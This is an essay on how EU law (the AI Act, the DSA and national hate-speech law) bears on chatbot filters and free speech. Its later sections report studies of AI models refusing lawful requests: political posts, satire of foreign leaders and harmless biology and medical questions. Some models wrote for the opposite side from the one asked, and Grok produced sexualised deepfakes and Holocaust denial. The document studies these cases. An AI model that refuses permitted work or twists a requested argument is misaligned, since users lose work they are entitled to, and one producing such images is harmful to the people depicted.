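In the copyright cases, people had posted or shared the files, but when a chatbot writes an essay, it is less clear whose rights a filter limits. In *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, Brown (2026) considers the AI, its user and its developer as possible rights-holders. He sees little reason to give today's AI its own right to free speech, since it seems to have no interests that the right would protect.

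The user has a better claim. If a campaigner asks a model for a leaflet, edits it and hands it out, the leaflet is plausibly her own expression. But the philosopher Fisher, whose work Brown discusses, argues that users lack enough control over a model's text to count as its sole author, because so many of the details come from the model. She concludes that AI-generated content does not qualify for the same protection as human content. Fisher's argument is weaker for the campaigner, who has read and adopted the leaflet, than for someone who posts whatever the model produces.

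In *Speech without a Speaker*, Bassini (2025) argues that the law can protect speech even if nobody qualifies as the speaker, because people have a right to receive information. He adds that the traditional suspicion of government control over speech applies equally when a machine produces the words. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for the best arguments against a tax has a right at stake even if she never publishes the answer.

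American scholars have reached a similar conclusion under the First Amendment. *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) relies partly on the rights of AI companies, but more on users' rights to speak and to listen. Brown cites a 1972 case on the right to listen, in which the US Supreme Court acknowledged that refusing a visa to Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, limited the rights of Americans who wanted to hear him speak, but ruled for the government.

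The right to receive information can also support regulation. Brown discusses Marciel's argument that citizens have a right to information because they need to be well informed to take part in democracy. A government could use this argument to justify stopping chatbots from spreading falsehoods. But Article 11 expressly protects people from interference by public authorities, so the government would still have to justify its filter under Article 52(1). The need for an informed public could count in favour of the filter at that stage.

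The provider may also have a free-speech claim, because it chooses how its model behaves. US courts have treated social media companies' moderation choices as expression, though Brown doubts that a safety rule always conveys a message. In the EU, a provider can avoid much of this argument by relying on its freedom to conduct a business, as Scarlet could.

No European court has settled the question. The Council of Europe notes that the European Court of Human Rights has not yet ruled on generative AI, and that the level of protection for AI-assisted expression is "still debated". It suggests considering how much the person controlled the process, how the developers designed the system, what the text conveys, and how closely it matches what the user intended. These criteria suit the campaigner's leaflet better than a simple question to a chatbot. Bassini's approach is more convincing there,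 because the right to receive information doesn't depend on who wrote the answer.

### Filters that companies choose for themselves

Suppose a provider blocks all essays about immigration and says it did so to comply with Article 55. A user who wants to rely on Article 11 must show that the EU is responsible for the block.

In the Polish case, the EU was responsible for the filtering because platforms had no realistic way to comply without it. A provider that offers the public a model capable of helping with biological weapons is in a similar position, because only a filter is effective enough while keeping the model open to the public. A court could therefore hold the EU responsible for a narrow weapons filter, even though Article 55 does not mention filters.

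The immigration filter is different because the provider could have dealt with manipulation in other ways, such as by looking for networks of automated accounts. Measure 5.1 of the Code lists filtering as one of several possible mitigations. The filter therefore looks like the company's own choice under the reasoning in the Polish case.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a company filters too much because it fears a fine. Poland argued that the EU was answerable for interference its institutions had anticipated. The Court based its decision on the law's direct consequences and did not decide whether a predictable overreaction would be enough to make the EU responsible. It also left open whether the measures individual platforms adopted would be lawful.

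If the EU were never responsible for companies' predictable overreactions to its laws, legislatures could escape the Charter by writing vague laws and leaving companies to suppress speech. But almost any rule about information would become a limit on free speech if every cautious decision by a company's lawyers counted as an act of the EU. A court would probably look for evidence that the law, or the officials enforcing it, had left the company little real choice. A binding Commission decision requiring a particular filter would make the EU's responsibility clear.

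A user could also argue that the authorities failed to protect her from the company. The Council of Europe notes that states must sometimes protect free expression in relations between private parties, and warns that disproportionate filters on AI tools can, at worst, become censorship. But no court has held that this duty entitles anyone to an answer from a chatbot.

### The ban on general monitoring

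The DSA now contains the ban on general monitoring that helped Scarlet and Netlog. Under Article 8, authorities may not impose a general obligation on "intermediary services" to monitor the information they transmit or store. These services handle other people's information. The earlier ban protected Netlog because it stored material its users had provided.

A chatbot's answers come from the provider's own model, so checking them is more like a newspaper reading its articles before printing them than a telephone company listening to its customers' calls. The DSA's ban on general monitoring obligations therefore probably doesn't protect a provider from a duty to check its model's output, but the CJEU has not ruled on this.

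The ban might still apply to some of what a chatbot company does. Users supply their own questions and documents, and the company may store them. A duty to search all that material looks more like the monitoring in the Netlog case. A company that hosts chatbots made by others may also be an intermediary for those chatbots. The AI Act leaves the DSA's liability rules for intermediaries, including Article 8, unchanged.

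Even without the ban, a provider could use much of the reasoning in the Scarlet case, because the Court examined fundamental rights separately. A large AI company that already runs filters would have a weaker objection on cost, but its privacy objection could be stronger, since people discuss their health, work and politics with chatbots, and a filter may have to scan every conversation to find a few dangerous ones.

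### Weapons instructions and false content

The table applies the Charter's test to two hypothetical EU laws. The first would make providers of public chatbots block practical instructions for making biological weapons. The second would make them block "false content", a phrase that appears in Recital 110 of the AI Act and in the Code.

| Requirement | Filter for weapons instructions | Filter for false content |
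|---|---|---|
| Provided for by law | The law could define the blocked material fairly precisely | "False" gives little guidance on disputed claims |
| Respects the essence of the right | Yes, if people can still discuss weapons and learn biology | Doubtful, if it covers political debate in general |
| Legitimate aim | Public safety | Fair elections or public health in some cases, but not the suppression of error for its own sake |
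| Suitable | Yes, because one answer may supply a missing step | Partly, but it would miss misleading statements that are true |
| Least onerous measure | Probably, if the filter is narrow | No, because corrections, links to sources and action against fake accounts restrict less |
| Separates what it should block from the rest | Fairly well, with errors in ordinary biology | Poorly, because it must judge truth and context |

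The CJEU's distinction between lawful and unlawful content doesn't fit the weapons filter exactly, because some of the information the filter blocks is lawful to publish. The law would have to define what providers must withhold and justify withholding it. A court could then assess how closely the filter follows that definition.

Even an accurate filter can block many harmless requests, because dangerous ones are rare. If 100 out of a million biology questions sought real help with a weapon, a filter that caught 99% of those and wrongly blocked 1% of the rest would stop 99 dangerous questions and about 10,000 harmless ones. The Court has never set an acceptable error rate. It might tolerate these errors if a single successful attack could kill thousands of people, but probably not to prevent mistaken claims about unemployment.

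The filter would also have to be as narrow as practical. Anthropic's loosening of its biology filters in August 2026 showed that a much narrower filter was possible. If the EU had made the earlier version compulsory, it would have struggled to defend that version as the least onerous measure once the narrower one was available.

A copyright filter can compare an upload with a song that the rightholder has supplied, but a filter for false content would have no similar file of true statements about politics. It would also have to detect when a user wants a false statement for a novel, a satire or a lesson on propaganda. In the Polish case, the Court held that platforms could not be required to block content that needed an independent assessment. If the Court applied the same limit to chatbots, a general filter for falsehood would be very hard to defend.

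A narrower rule might be lawful, such as a ban on chatbots giving the wrong date for an election. The provider could check answers against an official source. The rule would still need to allow a historian to ask about an earlier election or a novelist to invent one.

Neither filter could rely on the safeguards that kept the copyright rules from being struck down, because Article 55 has no express ban on blocking lawful content, no complaints procedure and no right to human review. Under the Code, mitigations should be suitable and necessary, but the Code is voluntary. This lack of safeguards is a weakness even for the weapons filter, and a strict court might want blocked researchers to have some way to appeal.

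The CJEU would probably not annul Article 55 for this reason. If an EU law has more than one possible meaning, the Court prefers the one that is compatible with the Charter. Since Article 55 doesn't mention filters, the Court could hold that it doesn't require providers to block lawful opinion. Such a ruling would help a provider resist the Commission, but it wouldn't protect users from a company that chose to filter anyway.

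### Who could bring a challenge?

A member state can ask the CJEU to annul an EU law, as Poland did, without having to show that the law harms it. But it must normally do so within about two months of publication, and the EU published the AI Act in July 2024. Companies and individuals face the same deadline and must usually show that a law of this kind concerns them directly and individually, which is very difficult.

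If the Commission fines a provider or makes another binding decision against it, the provider can challenge that decision and argue that Article 55 itself violates the Charter, even though the deadline for challenging the Act directly has passed. A member state can also challenge the decision.

Users would probably have to challenge a filter in a national court first. Scarlet and Netlog reached the CJEU because Belgian courts asked it to interpret EU law. Suppose a virologist pays for a chatbot and sues the provider because a filter keeps blocking her work. If the provider replies that Article 55 requires the filter, the national court can ask the CJEU whether that is correct and, if so, whether Article 55 is valid, since only the CJEU can declare an EU law invalid.

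The virologist could easily lose before the case got that far, because the provider's terms of service may allow it to refuse requests. The provider might also say the filter is its own policy, in which case the national court would have no reason to ask about Article 55. She could not sue the EU in the European Court of Human Rights, because the EU has not joined the Convention.

These cases are also slow. The CJEU ruled on Poland's challenge almost three years after Poland brought it, and on Scarlet's filter more than seven years after SABAM first went to court. A chatbot company would probably have replaced both the model and its filter by then.

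## Which other EU rules restrict what AI systems may produce?

Since 2 December 2026, a rule in Article 5 of the EU AI Act has in effect required many AI companies to block certain sexual images. This rule doesn't depend on systemic risk. Other limits on output come from the DSA, national criminal law and Article 50 of the AI Act. People can easily blame Article 55 for all these limits, as Mchangama did for the DSA's duty on platforms.

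### Manipulative techniques

Article 5 lists the practices that the AI Act prohibits outright, whatever the size of the model. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) has banned AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that harmfully exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

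An app that poses as a friend and talks a lonely user into handing over his savings would be a clear case of prohibited manipulation, but a chatbot that makes a good argument for nuclear power would not. According to Recital 29 of the Act, the relevant harm is mainly to health or financial interests, and lawful advertising is not in itself manipulation.

The final Code's definition of harmful manipulation does not include these conditions about decisions and harm. The political consultant's fake accounts therefore fit that definition easily but might not be prohibited by Article 5, because a voter who stays at home suffers no obvious loss of health or money.

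This ban targets a method rather than any kind of content, legal or illegal. The method may use true statements, false ones or both, and a company can comply without blocking any subject.

### Sexual images without consent

The new ban covers two kinds of material, described in points (ba) and (bb), which the amending law adds to Article 5. The law's official text is on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database.

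Point (ba) concerns "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show that person "engaged in sexually explicit activities". The ban applies unless the person has given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". Point (bb) concerns child sexual abuse material, as a 2011 EU directive defines it. That definition covers visual depictions and live performances, so neither point applies to a written story.

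The ban applies to providers that intend their AI systems to make such material, as with the "nudify" apps that undress people in photographs. It also covers providers that have some other purpose, if the material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical changes. In that case, a provider breaks the law only if it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent the material and to correct misuse.

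The ban also applies to deployers, meaning those who use an AI system under their own authority, if they use it to make such material. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. Criminal law therefore covers a teenager who fakes a nude image of a classmate at home, while the AI Act covers the company that supplied the tool.

Recital 12 of the amending law, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, suggests safeguards such as cleaning the training data, refusal training, filters, usage restrictions, and ways for people to report abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. They must also account for foreseeable attempts to get round them.

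A provider can choose among these measures, as it can under the Code. But here the law specifies the output that the provider must prevent, and a general image generator can hardly prevent it without refusing or filtering some requests. This is much closer to a compulsory filter than anything in Article 55. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), more than double the maximum for a breach of Article 55.

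Child sexual abuse material is illegal throughout the EU. A 2024 directive requires member states to criminalise publishing sexual deepfakes of adults without their consent where this is likely to cause serious harm, but they have until June 2027 to do so. It does not require them to punish someone who makes such an image and shows it to nobody. The ban therefore mostly targets illegal content, but it also stops systems from producing some images that it may not be a crime to create.

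The legislature tried to limit the effect on lawful expression. Recital 12 excludes cartoonish or physically impossible depictions, nudes that don't show an identifiable person, and partial nudity that leaves the intimate parts covered. A caricature of a naked prime minister is allowed, but a photorealistic version is not, even as satire. Under Recital 13, authorities can still generate abuse material to investigate crimes where national law permits, and testers can check whether a system produces it.

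Filters will probably block more than the law requires. A company cannot tell from a photograph whether the person in it has agreed to the edit, or whether the user is that person. Blocking all nude edits of real-looking people is cheaper than collecting proof of consent, and few mainstream companies will want to answer for a mistake. Some artists, and some adults editing pictures of themselves, will therefore have their edits blocked.

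Recital 14 states that the bans are justified limits on freedom of expression, partly because they are "closely tailored". The CJEU doesn't have to agree, but the bans are easier to justify under the Charter than a filter for false content would be, because they define the material fairly precisely and protect identifiable victims without requiring providers to decide whether political claims are true. Like Article 55, however, they give users no procedure for challenging a mistaken block.

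The Commission has not yet decided how it will interpret the ban. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that a consultation on draft guidelines runs until 8 January 2027.

### The Grok scandal

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of real people. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that Grok had published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. The legal scholar Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that at least 23,000 images were child sexual abuse material.

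On 7 May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed on the ban. According to Kroet, Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's negotiators, said that people saw a "lacuna in the law" on deepfakes and a chance to fill it with the amending law.

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule, because the DSA already required X to deal with the risks Grok created. She makes a strong case about Grok, but the ban also covers separate nudify apps. Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* points out that the DSA can cover an AI tool inside a large platform but may not cover those apps.

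### How the DSA's duty differs from Article 55

The DSA also imposes a duty to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which people often confuse with the AI Act's. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to models because of their capabilities, while Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA apply to online platforms and search engines because of their reach. The DSA duty applies once a service has 45 million monthly users in the EU and the Commission has designated it as "very large".

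The text of the DSA lists the systemic risks it covers, including the spread of illegal content and negative effects on fundamental rights, elections, public debate, public security, public health and children. These risks don't have to be specific to advanced AI capabilities. A false rumour about a polling station can therefore contribute to a systemic risk under the DSA whether a person or a small AI model wrote it.

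The DSA's duty covers illegal content directly, and lawful content when it contributes to one of the other harms. It is a more natural basis than Article 55 for official pressure on political speech, and Breton cited the DSA in his letters. In March 2024, over a year before Article 55 applied, the Commission used the DSA to ask eight large services, including Bing and X, how they dealt with risks from generative AI, such as false answers and deepfakes that could mislead voters.

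The Digital Services Act's duty to mitigate systemic risk can cover lawful content without requiring companies to remove it. Article 35 of that act requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" mitigation, with particular attention to how the measures affect fundamental rights. For example, the Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections suggest that AI tools draw on official information about voting and warn users about possible mistakes.

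A fraud case illustrates what the Commission asks for in practice. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act (DSA) by failing to protect users from scam advertisements (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It suggested checking advertisers' identities, making scams easier to report, sharing signals with banks, and improving ways to "detect and act on" the advertisements. The last of these means removing content, but scams are illegal. Meta can still reply to the findings. Fines under the DSA can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

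The DSA also lets outsiders check more than the Code does. The largest services must undergo independent audits, publish versions of their risk reports and give researchers access to data. Under the Code, the full Model Report goes only to the AI Office.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

A chatbot can come under the DSA's systemic-risk duties if it is a very large search engine or platform, or part of one.

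ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to be designated under the Digital Services Act, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, published on 31 August 2026, calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can answer questions by searching the web. As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not yet have to comply with the extra duties, which start in January 2027.

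Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation rests on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function. But many conversations involve no search. For example, the DSA should cover a request to name the candidates in a local election but may not cover a conversation about whom to vote for, according to Stan (2026) in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*.

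That conversation could still come under Article 34 of the DSA, which also covers risks from "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as one. They add that even without this argument, the Commission could examine how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources. If the Commission accepts that the chat function is a related system, OpenAI will have to consider how ordinary political conversations affect elections, including those in which every statement is lawful.

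Classifying ChatGPT as a platform would have caused a different problem. Platforms are generally not liable for illegal material their users post until they know about it. Stan explains that giving ChatGPT this protection would have implied that its answers are other people's content, even though OpenAI's own model writes them.

Designating ChatGPT as a search engine also has a disadvantage for users. The DSA gives only users of platforms the right to complain about a removal, so the designation gives no right of appeal to someone whose lawful request ChatGPT refuses.

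### Grok as part of X

X has counted as a very large platform under the Digital Services Act since 2023, and the Act covers Grok as part of X. On 26 January 2026, the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a formal investigation. The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and mitigated the risks of adding Grok, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's well-being. It is also examining whether X should have sent it a special risk report before the launch.

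Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentions Grok as a risk. In one of them, X classifies the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. This seems right, since Grok published the images on X, and risk assessments would be much less useful if platforms could leave out their most troublesome features.

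More than ten months after the investigation opened, the Commission has not announced a decision. The fine it imposed on X in December 2025 was for other breaches. If the Commission takes this long over some of the most clearly illegal content, formal proceedings seem unlikely to force a company to remove lawful opinions quickly.

### Which law applies first

Two recitals are meant to limit overlap between the AI Act and the DSA. According to Recital 118 of the original AI Act, the DSA's risk rules apply to models that form part of very large platforms or search engines. The corresponding duties in the AI Act "should be presumed to be fulfilled" unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover.

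The risk of a model helping with biological weapons, for example, would mostly remain under Article 55, whereas illegal posts and election rumours fit the DSA better. But a recital cannot remove a duty, and it is unclear how far the presumption holds when a platform has not assessed the risks. X's reports contain no assessment of Grok that could replace one under the AI Act.

Recital 32 of the 2026 amendment adds a similar rule for AI systems. If a system is, or is part of, a very large platform or search engine, the DSA's risk assessment, mitigation and audit are the "first point of entry" for assessing it. The AI Office can still act afterwards if the system breaches the AI Act, for example by producing the sexual images that Article 5 now bans. The authorities enforcing the two laws must take each other's fines into account so that the total is proportionate.

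The same recital lets officials use information they obtained under one of the laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If a provider gave the AI Office a list of refusal topics, the DSA team would, on this wording, need the provider's consent to use it in a case about election risks.

### Hate speech under national law

The DSA requires platforms to deal with illegal content, but mostly leaves other laws to define what is illegal. For hate speech, these are largely national criminal laws. A 2008 EU decision requires every member state to punish public incitement to violence or hatred against groups defined by race, religion or ethnic origin. Countries can go further. Germany, unlike some other member states, bans the public display of Nazi symbols, with exceptions for purposes such as teaching and art.

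These laws target illegal content, although what counts as illegal can vary by country. They also apply mainly to people who speak publicly and intentionally. A user who asks a chatbot for a racist tirade and posts it may commit a crime. It is much less clear that the company does, since the chatbot answered in private and a model cannot have criminal intent.

Grok is a harder case because it replies publicly on X under its own account. In November 2025, Paris prosecutors expanded an existing investigation of X to include Grok posts that denied the Holocaust. The Commission had asked X that September about antisemitic content Grok produced in mid-2025, according to the news site IT-Online. Even without Article 55, a company has good reasons under French and German law to train its chatbot not to deny the Holocaust in public.

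Criminal hate speech is also narrower than the "hateful" content among the Code's examples of possible risks, which could include lawful material.

### Labels

Article 50 of the AI Act requires disclosure but does not require anyone to remove content. Providers must make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. They must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a format that software can read, such as a watermark. Jarovsky reports that systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking their output. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

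Deployers must disclose deepfakes. For obviously artistic or satirical works, they can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. They must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A campaigner who edits an AI-generated leaflet and publishes it under her own name would therefore not need to label it.

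These duties apply regardless of what the text or image conveys, so they do not target either illegal or lawful content. A label may still make readers distrust an accurate leaflet, and a platform could use the hidden mark to show AI-generated posts to fewer people. Under Recital 136 of the AI Act, however, the label should not influence whether anyone treats the content as illegal.

### The rules compared

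| Rule | Who must comply | Content covered | Is blocking in effect required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5: manipulative techniques | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Neither illegal nor lawful content as such, but harmful methods | No |
| AI Act, Article 5: intimate images without consent | Providers, and deployers who set out to make them | Mostly illegal, with some private images that may be lawful to create | Yes, if users could otherwise easily make them |
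| AI Act, Article 5: child sexual abuse material | Providers, and deployers who set out to make it | Illegal | Yes, if users could otherwise easily make it |
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Very large platforms and search engines | Illegal content, and lawful content that contributes to listed harms | Often for illegal content, not for lawful content |
| National hate-speech law | Mainly people who publish the speech | Illegal, but definitions vary by country | Probably for a chatbot's public posts, unclear for private answers |
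| AI Act, Article 50: labelling | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Neither, because it applies whatever the content | No, only marking or disclosure |

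## How much lawful speech do models refuse, and is the Act the cause?

A chatbot may decline a lawful request because of one of these laws, the company's own policy or a mistake. Researchers began measuring refusals before the AI Act became law. Between early 2024 and late 2025, some leading chatbots became much more willing to argue controversial political positions. But in 2026, some of the most capable models refused many harmless biology questions.

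### Political requests

For *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2024), Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama gave six chatbots the same 28 prompts in January 2024, six months before the EU published the AI Act. Ten prompts were requests for the arguments people make for a controversial view, and 18 were requests for a Facebook post promoting one. The subjects included abortion, transgender athletes and whether Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory.

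Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama left out one chatbot because its answers were unreliable. The other five refused 41% of the prompts on average, from 7% for AI21 Labs' chatbot to 64% for Anthropic's Claude, which wrote none of the Facebook posts it was asked for. Four of the five would write a post in favour of letting transgender women compete in women's tournaments but refused to write one against it. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama describe this evidence as anecdotal.

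Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test for *That Violates My Policies*, which also criticises the Act on legal grounds. Between 26 August and 10 September 2025, they gave each of eight models 64 lawful but controversial prompts. They counted an answer as a refusal if the model declined or argued against what the user had asked for, but not if it did the task and added counterarguments.

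| Model tested in 2025 | Has the provider signed the Code's safety chapter? | Refused in 2024 | Refused in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok 4 | Yes | Not tested | 0% |
| Mistral AI, Mistral Medium 3.1 | Yes | Not tested | 5% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | No | Not tested | 5% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 54% | 9% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Yes | 29% | 20% |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V3.1 | No | Not tested | 20% |
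| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | 64% | 27% |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 | No | Not tested | 47% |

The average refusal rate for 2025 is about 17%. In its summary of the report, The Future of Free Speech says outright refusal has "declined and become rare". "Rare" fairly describes Grok, Llama and Mistral's model, but not Claude or Qwen3. The table may overstate outright refusals because it also counts answers that argued the opposite case.

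With 64 prompts, a refusal rate of 20% has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points. OpenAI's apparent improvement could therefore be due to chance, but Google's and Anthropic's are too large for chance to explain. The researchers also added new prompts in 2025, so the two years are not strictly comparable.

In another chapter of the report by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, the Princeton researchers Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro drew their subjects from news headlines instead of hand-picking them. They used AI models to turn 50 headlines from news sources popular in the United States into 264 opinion questions. They then asked four models to argue both "yes" and "no" to each question, and to write a social media post for each side.

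No model refused outright. But when Greene and Shapiro asked for a post on the "no" side, OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek's V3 wrote one for the "yes" side 22% of the time. For example, when asked to argue that suspending a professor for online comments about Gaza would not infringe academic freedom, GPT-4o wrote that it would. A user can see that such a post argues the wrong side but can't tell whether the cause is a policy or a mistake.

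Some of these reversals were probably mistakes, because the instructions were rather convoluted. Greene and Shapiro also used an AI model to judge which side each post took, and it was right only 89% of the time when they checked it against human coders. The 22% reversal rate is high enough to take seriously, but rates of a few per cent could easily be measurement error.

### Criticism of governments

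The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, published in July 2026, covers a narrower kind of speech. The Board is a group of experts who decide disputes about content on Meta's platforms, and a trust set up by Meta funds its work. In March 2026, the Board asked ten models from six companies for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions in ten places. It also asked for the models' opinions of those leaders and institutions, and for material referring to violence. It collected 13,524 responses.

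The models refused 34% of requests for critical flyers and poems about five places that punish criticism of the authorities, such as Thailand and Saudi Arabia, and 14% of those about five places that do not, such as Britain and Chile. Claude Sonnet 4 always wrote the flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles but never the one against the king of Thailand. Some of its refusals included the claim that it did not produce such material about any head of state.

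Refusal rates varied widely between models. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests, while GPT-5.2 refused slightly under a quarter for both groups of places. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% for the freer places and 59% for the others. For Llama 4 Maverick, the rates were 0% and 30%.

This supports the free-speech advocates' worry that repressive laws may be affecting what people can write in countries where those laws do not apply, since the Oversight Board sent its requests from Australia. But the Board did not establish why the models behaved as they did, and Taiwan does not fit the pattern, because it has strong protections for speech and still had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten. The sensitivity of the subject seems to explain that rate better than any law does.

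None of the ten places is in the EU, so the results don't show whether models protect European politicians from criticism. The Board also switched off the cloud companies' optional content filters, so it measured only the models' own refusals. A chatbot with an extra filter might refuse more.

### Harmless questions about biology and cybersecurity

Models refuse harmless requests most often in biology. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions. One task was to design a protein that binds to a target. The target was an ordinary human protein in the harmless version, came from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version, and was a bacterial toxin in the riskiest version.

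Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused 91.5% of the harmless versions. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%, while the models from Google, Amazon and Mistral each refused less than 4%.

A model can be careful without being this restrictive. Grok 4.20 refused 82% of the riskiest versions but only 3% of the harmless ones, whereas Kimi refused nearly everything. *BioTIER* (2026), which tested 52 models, also concludes that a model can refuse more of the dangerous requests without refusing more of the harmless ones. Most of those models answered the large majority of harmless biology questions.

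*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson et al., 2026) tested Fable 5 before Anthropic loosened its biology filters in August 2026. The model refused 17.4% of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and 20% of questions about published medical research. When given the symptoms of patients with rare diseases, it refused to suggest a diagnosis in 99.4% of cases. GPT-5 and two earlier Claude models refused none of the rare-disease cases and at most 0.4% of the exam questions.

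Many of the rare-disease cases involved inherited metabolic disorders, such as phenylketonuria, which have no obvious connection with weapons. When Okonkwo and colleagues reworded the requests more neutrally, Fable 5 still refused about nine in ten. Anthropic had said that an older model would answer blocked questions, but the researchers, who used its programming interface, found no sign of this in the 1,945 refusals they recorded.

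Refusal rates depend heavily on what researchers ask, so no single figure can describe how much lawful material a model withholds. Claude Opus 4.6 refused a third of the harmless protein-design tasks in *RefusalBench* but 0.2% of the medical exam questions.

Anthropic says it is working to make its cybersecurity filters block fewer harmless requests. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes a harmless security question that larger models refused and smaller ones answered. It also describes a filter that blocked a request for a synthetic biology study plan.

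Companies seldom publish false-positive rates for their deployed filters. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said that its safeguards were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but that figure includes correct blocks as well as mistaken ones. Researchers can measure experimental filters more fully. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), a filter called LADE wrongly flagged 0% to 12% of 750 harmless cybersecurity questions and 3% to 14% of 1,000 harmless health questions, depending on which model it was protecting. The researchers chose questions close to sensitive subjects, so the error rate in everyday use would probably be lower.

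### Why a small error rate blocks so many requests

The weapons filter in the earlier example wrongly blocked about 100 harmless questions for every dangerous one it stopped. The ratio can be worse for a filter that checks every request, because harmful ones are rarer still. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 million requests and 1 in 100,000 is harmful, which makes 1,000 harmful requests. The filter catches all of them, but it also blocks 0.4% of the harmless ones:

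99,999,000 × 0.004 ≈ 400,000.

The filter therefore blocks about 400 harmless requests for every harmful one, although it is right about 99.6% of the harmless requests it checks.

The company can improve this by making the filter more accurate or by applying it to fewer requests. For example, if 2 million of the requests are about biology and these include all the harmful ones, the company could check only those.

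| Filter | Requests checked | False-positive rate | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks everything | 100 million | 0.4% | 1,000 | About 400,000 |
| Checks everything, more accurately | 100 million | 0.05% | 1,000 | About 50,000 |
| Checks only biology | 2 million | 0.4% | 1,000 | About 8,000 |
| Checks only biology, less accurately | 2 million | 5% | 1,000 | About 100,000 |

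Harmless biology questions look more like dangerous ones than recipes do, so a filter is likely to make more mistakes with them. The last row accounts for this. A narrower filter still helps in this example, but the people it wrongly refuses are all biologists, doctors and students.

Companies often lower the false-positive rate by making the filter less sensitive, which lets some harmful requests through. If the more accurate filter in the second row missed 10% of harmful requests, the company would avoid 350,000 wrongful blocks but answer 100 harmful requests. That might be worse than the wrongful blocks if one of the 100 led to an epidemic. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it knowingly accepted many false positives because misuse could be catastrophic.

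With political opinion, there is no comparable danger to set against hundreds of thousands of wrongful blocks.

### Did refusals rise when the Act took effect?

Models from Google and Anthropic refused much less often in the weeks after August 2025, when the duty to mitigate systemic risk began to apply, than in January 2024, before the Act was law. If the duty were making companies suppress political opinion, we would expect refusals to have risen around August 2025. The heavy refusals of early 2024 cannot have been a response to a duty in force, although companies already knew that the Act was coming.

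This is still a weak test of the Act's effect. Claude Sonnet 4 came out in May 2025, and models that old have until August 2027 to comply. Refusals might also have fallen even further without the Act. The 2025 results are more useful as a baseline for later comparisons.

These political studies cannot show whether refusals changed after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, because the researchers collected all their data earlier. In biology, Anthropic loosened Fable 5's filters five days after the powers began. But in *RefusalBench*, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 77% of the harmless protein-design tasks, up from about 33% for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Anthropic released all three models while the duty was in force but before the AI Office could enforce it, so neither the start of the duty nor the start of enforcement can explain the increase.

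In 2025, models from companies that signed the Code's safety chapter did not refuse more political prompts than models from other companies. The five signatories' models refused 12% on average and the three non-signatories' models refused 24%, mainly because of Alibaba's high refusal rate. Both groups included models that refused almost no harmless biology tasks and models that refused most of them.

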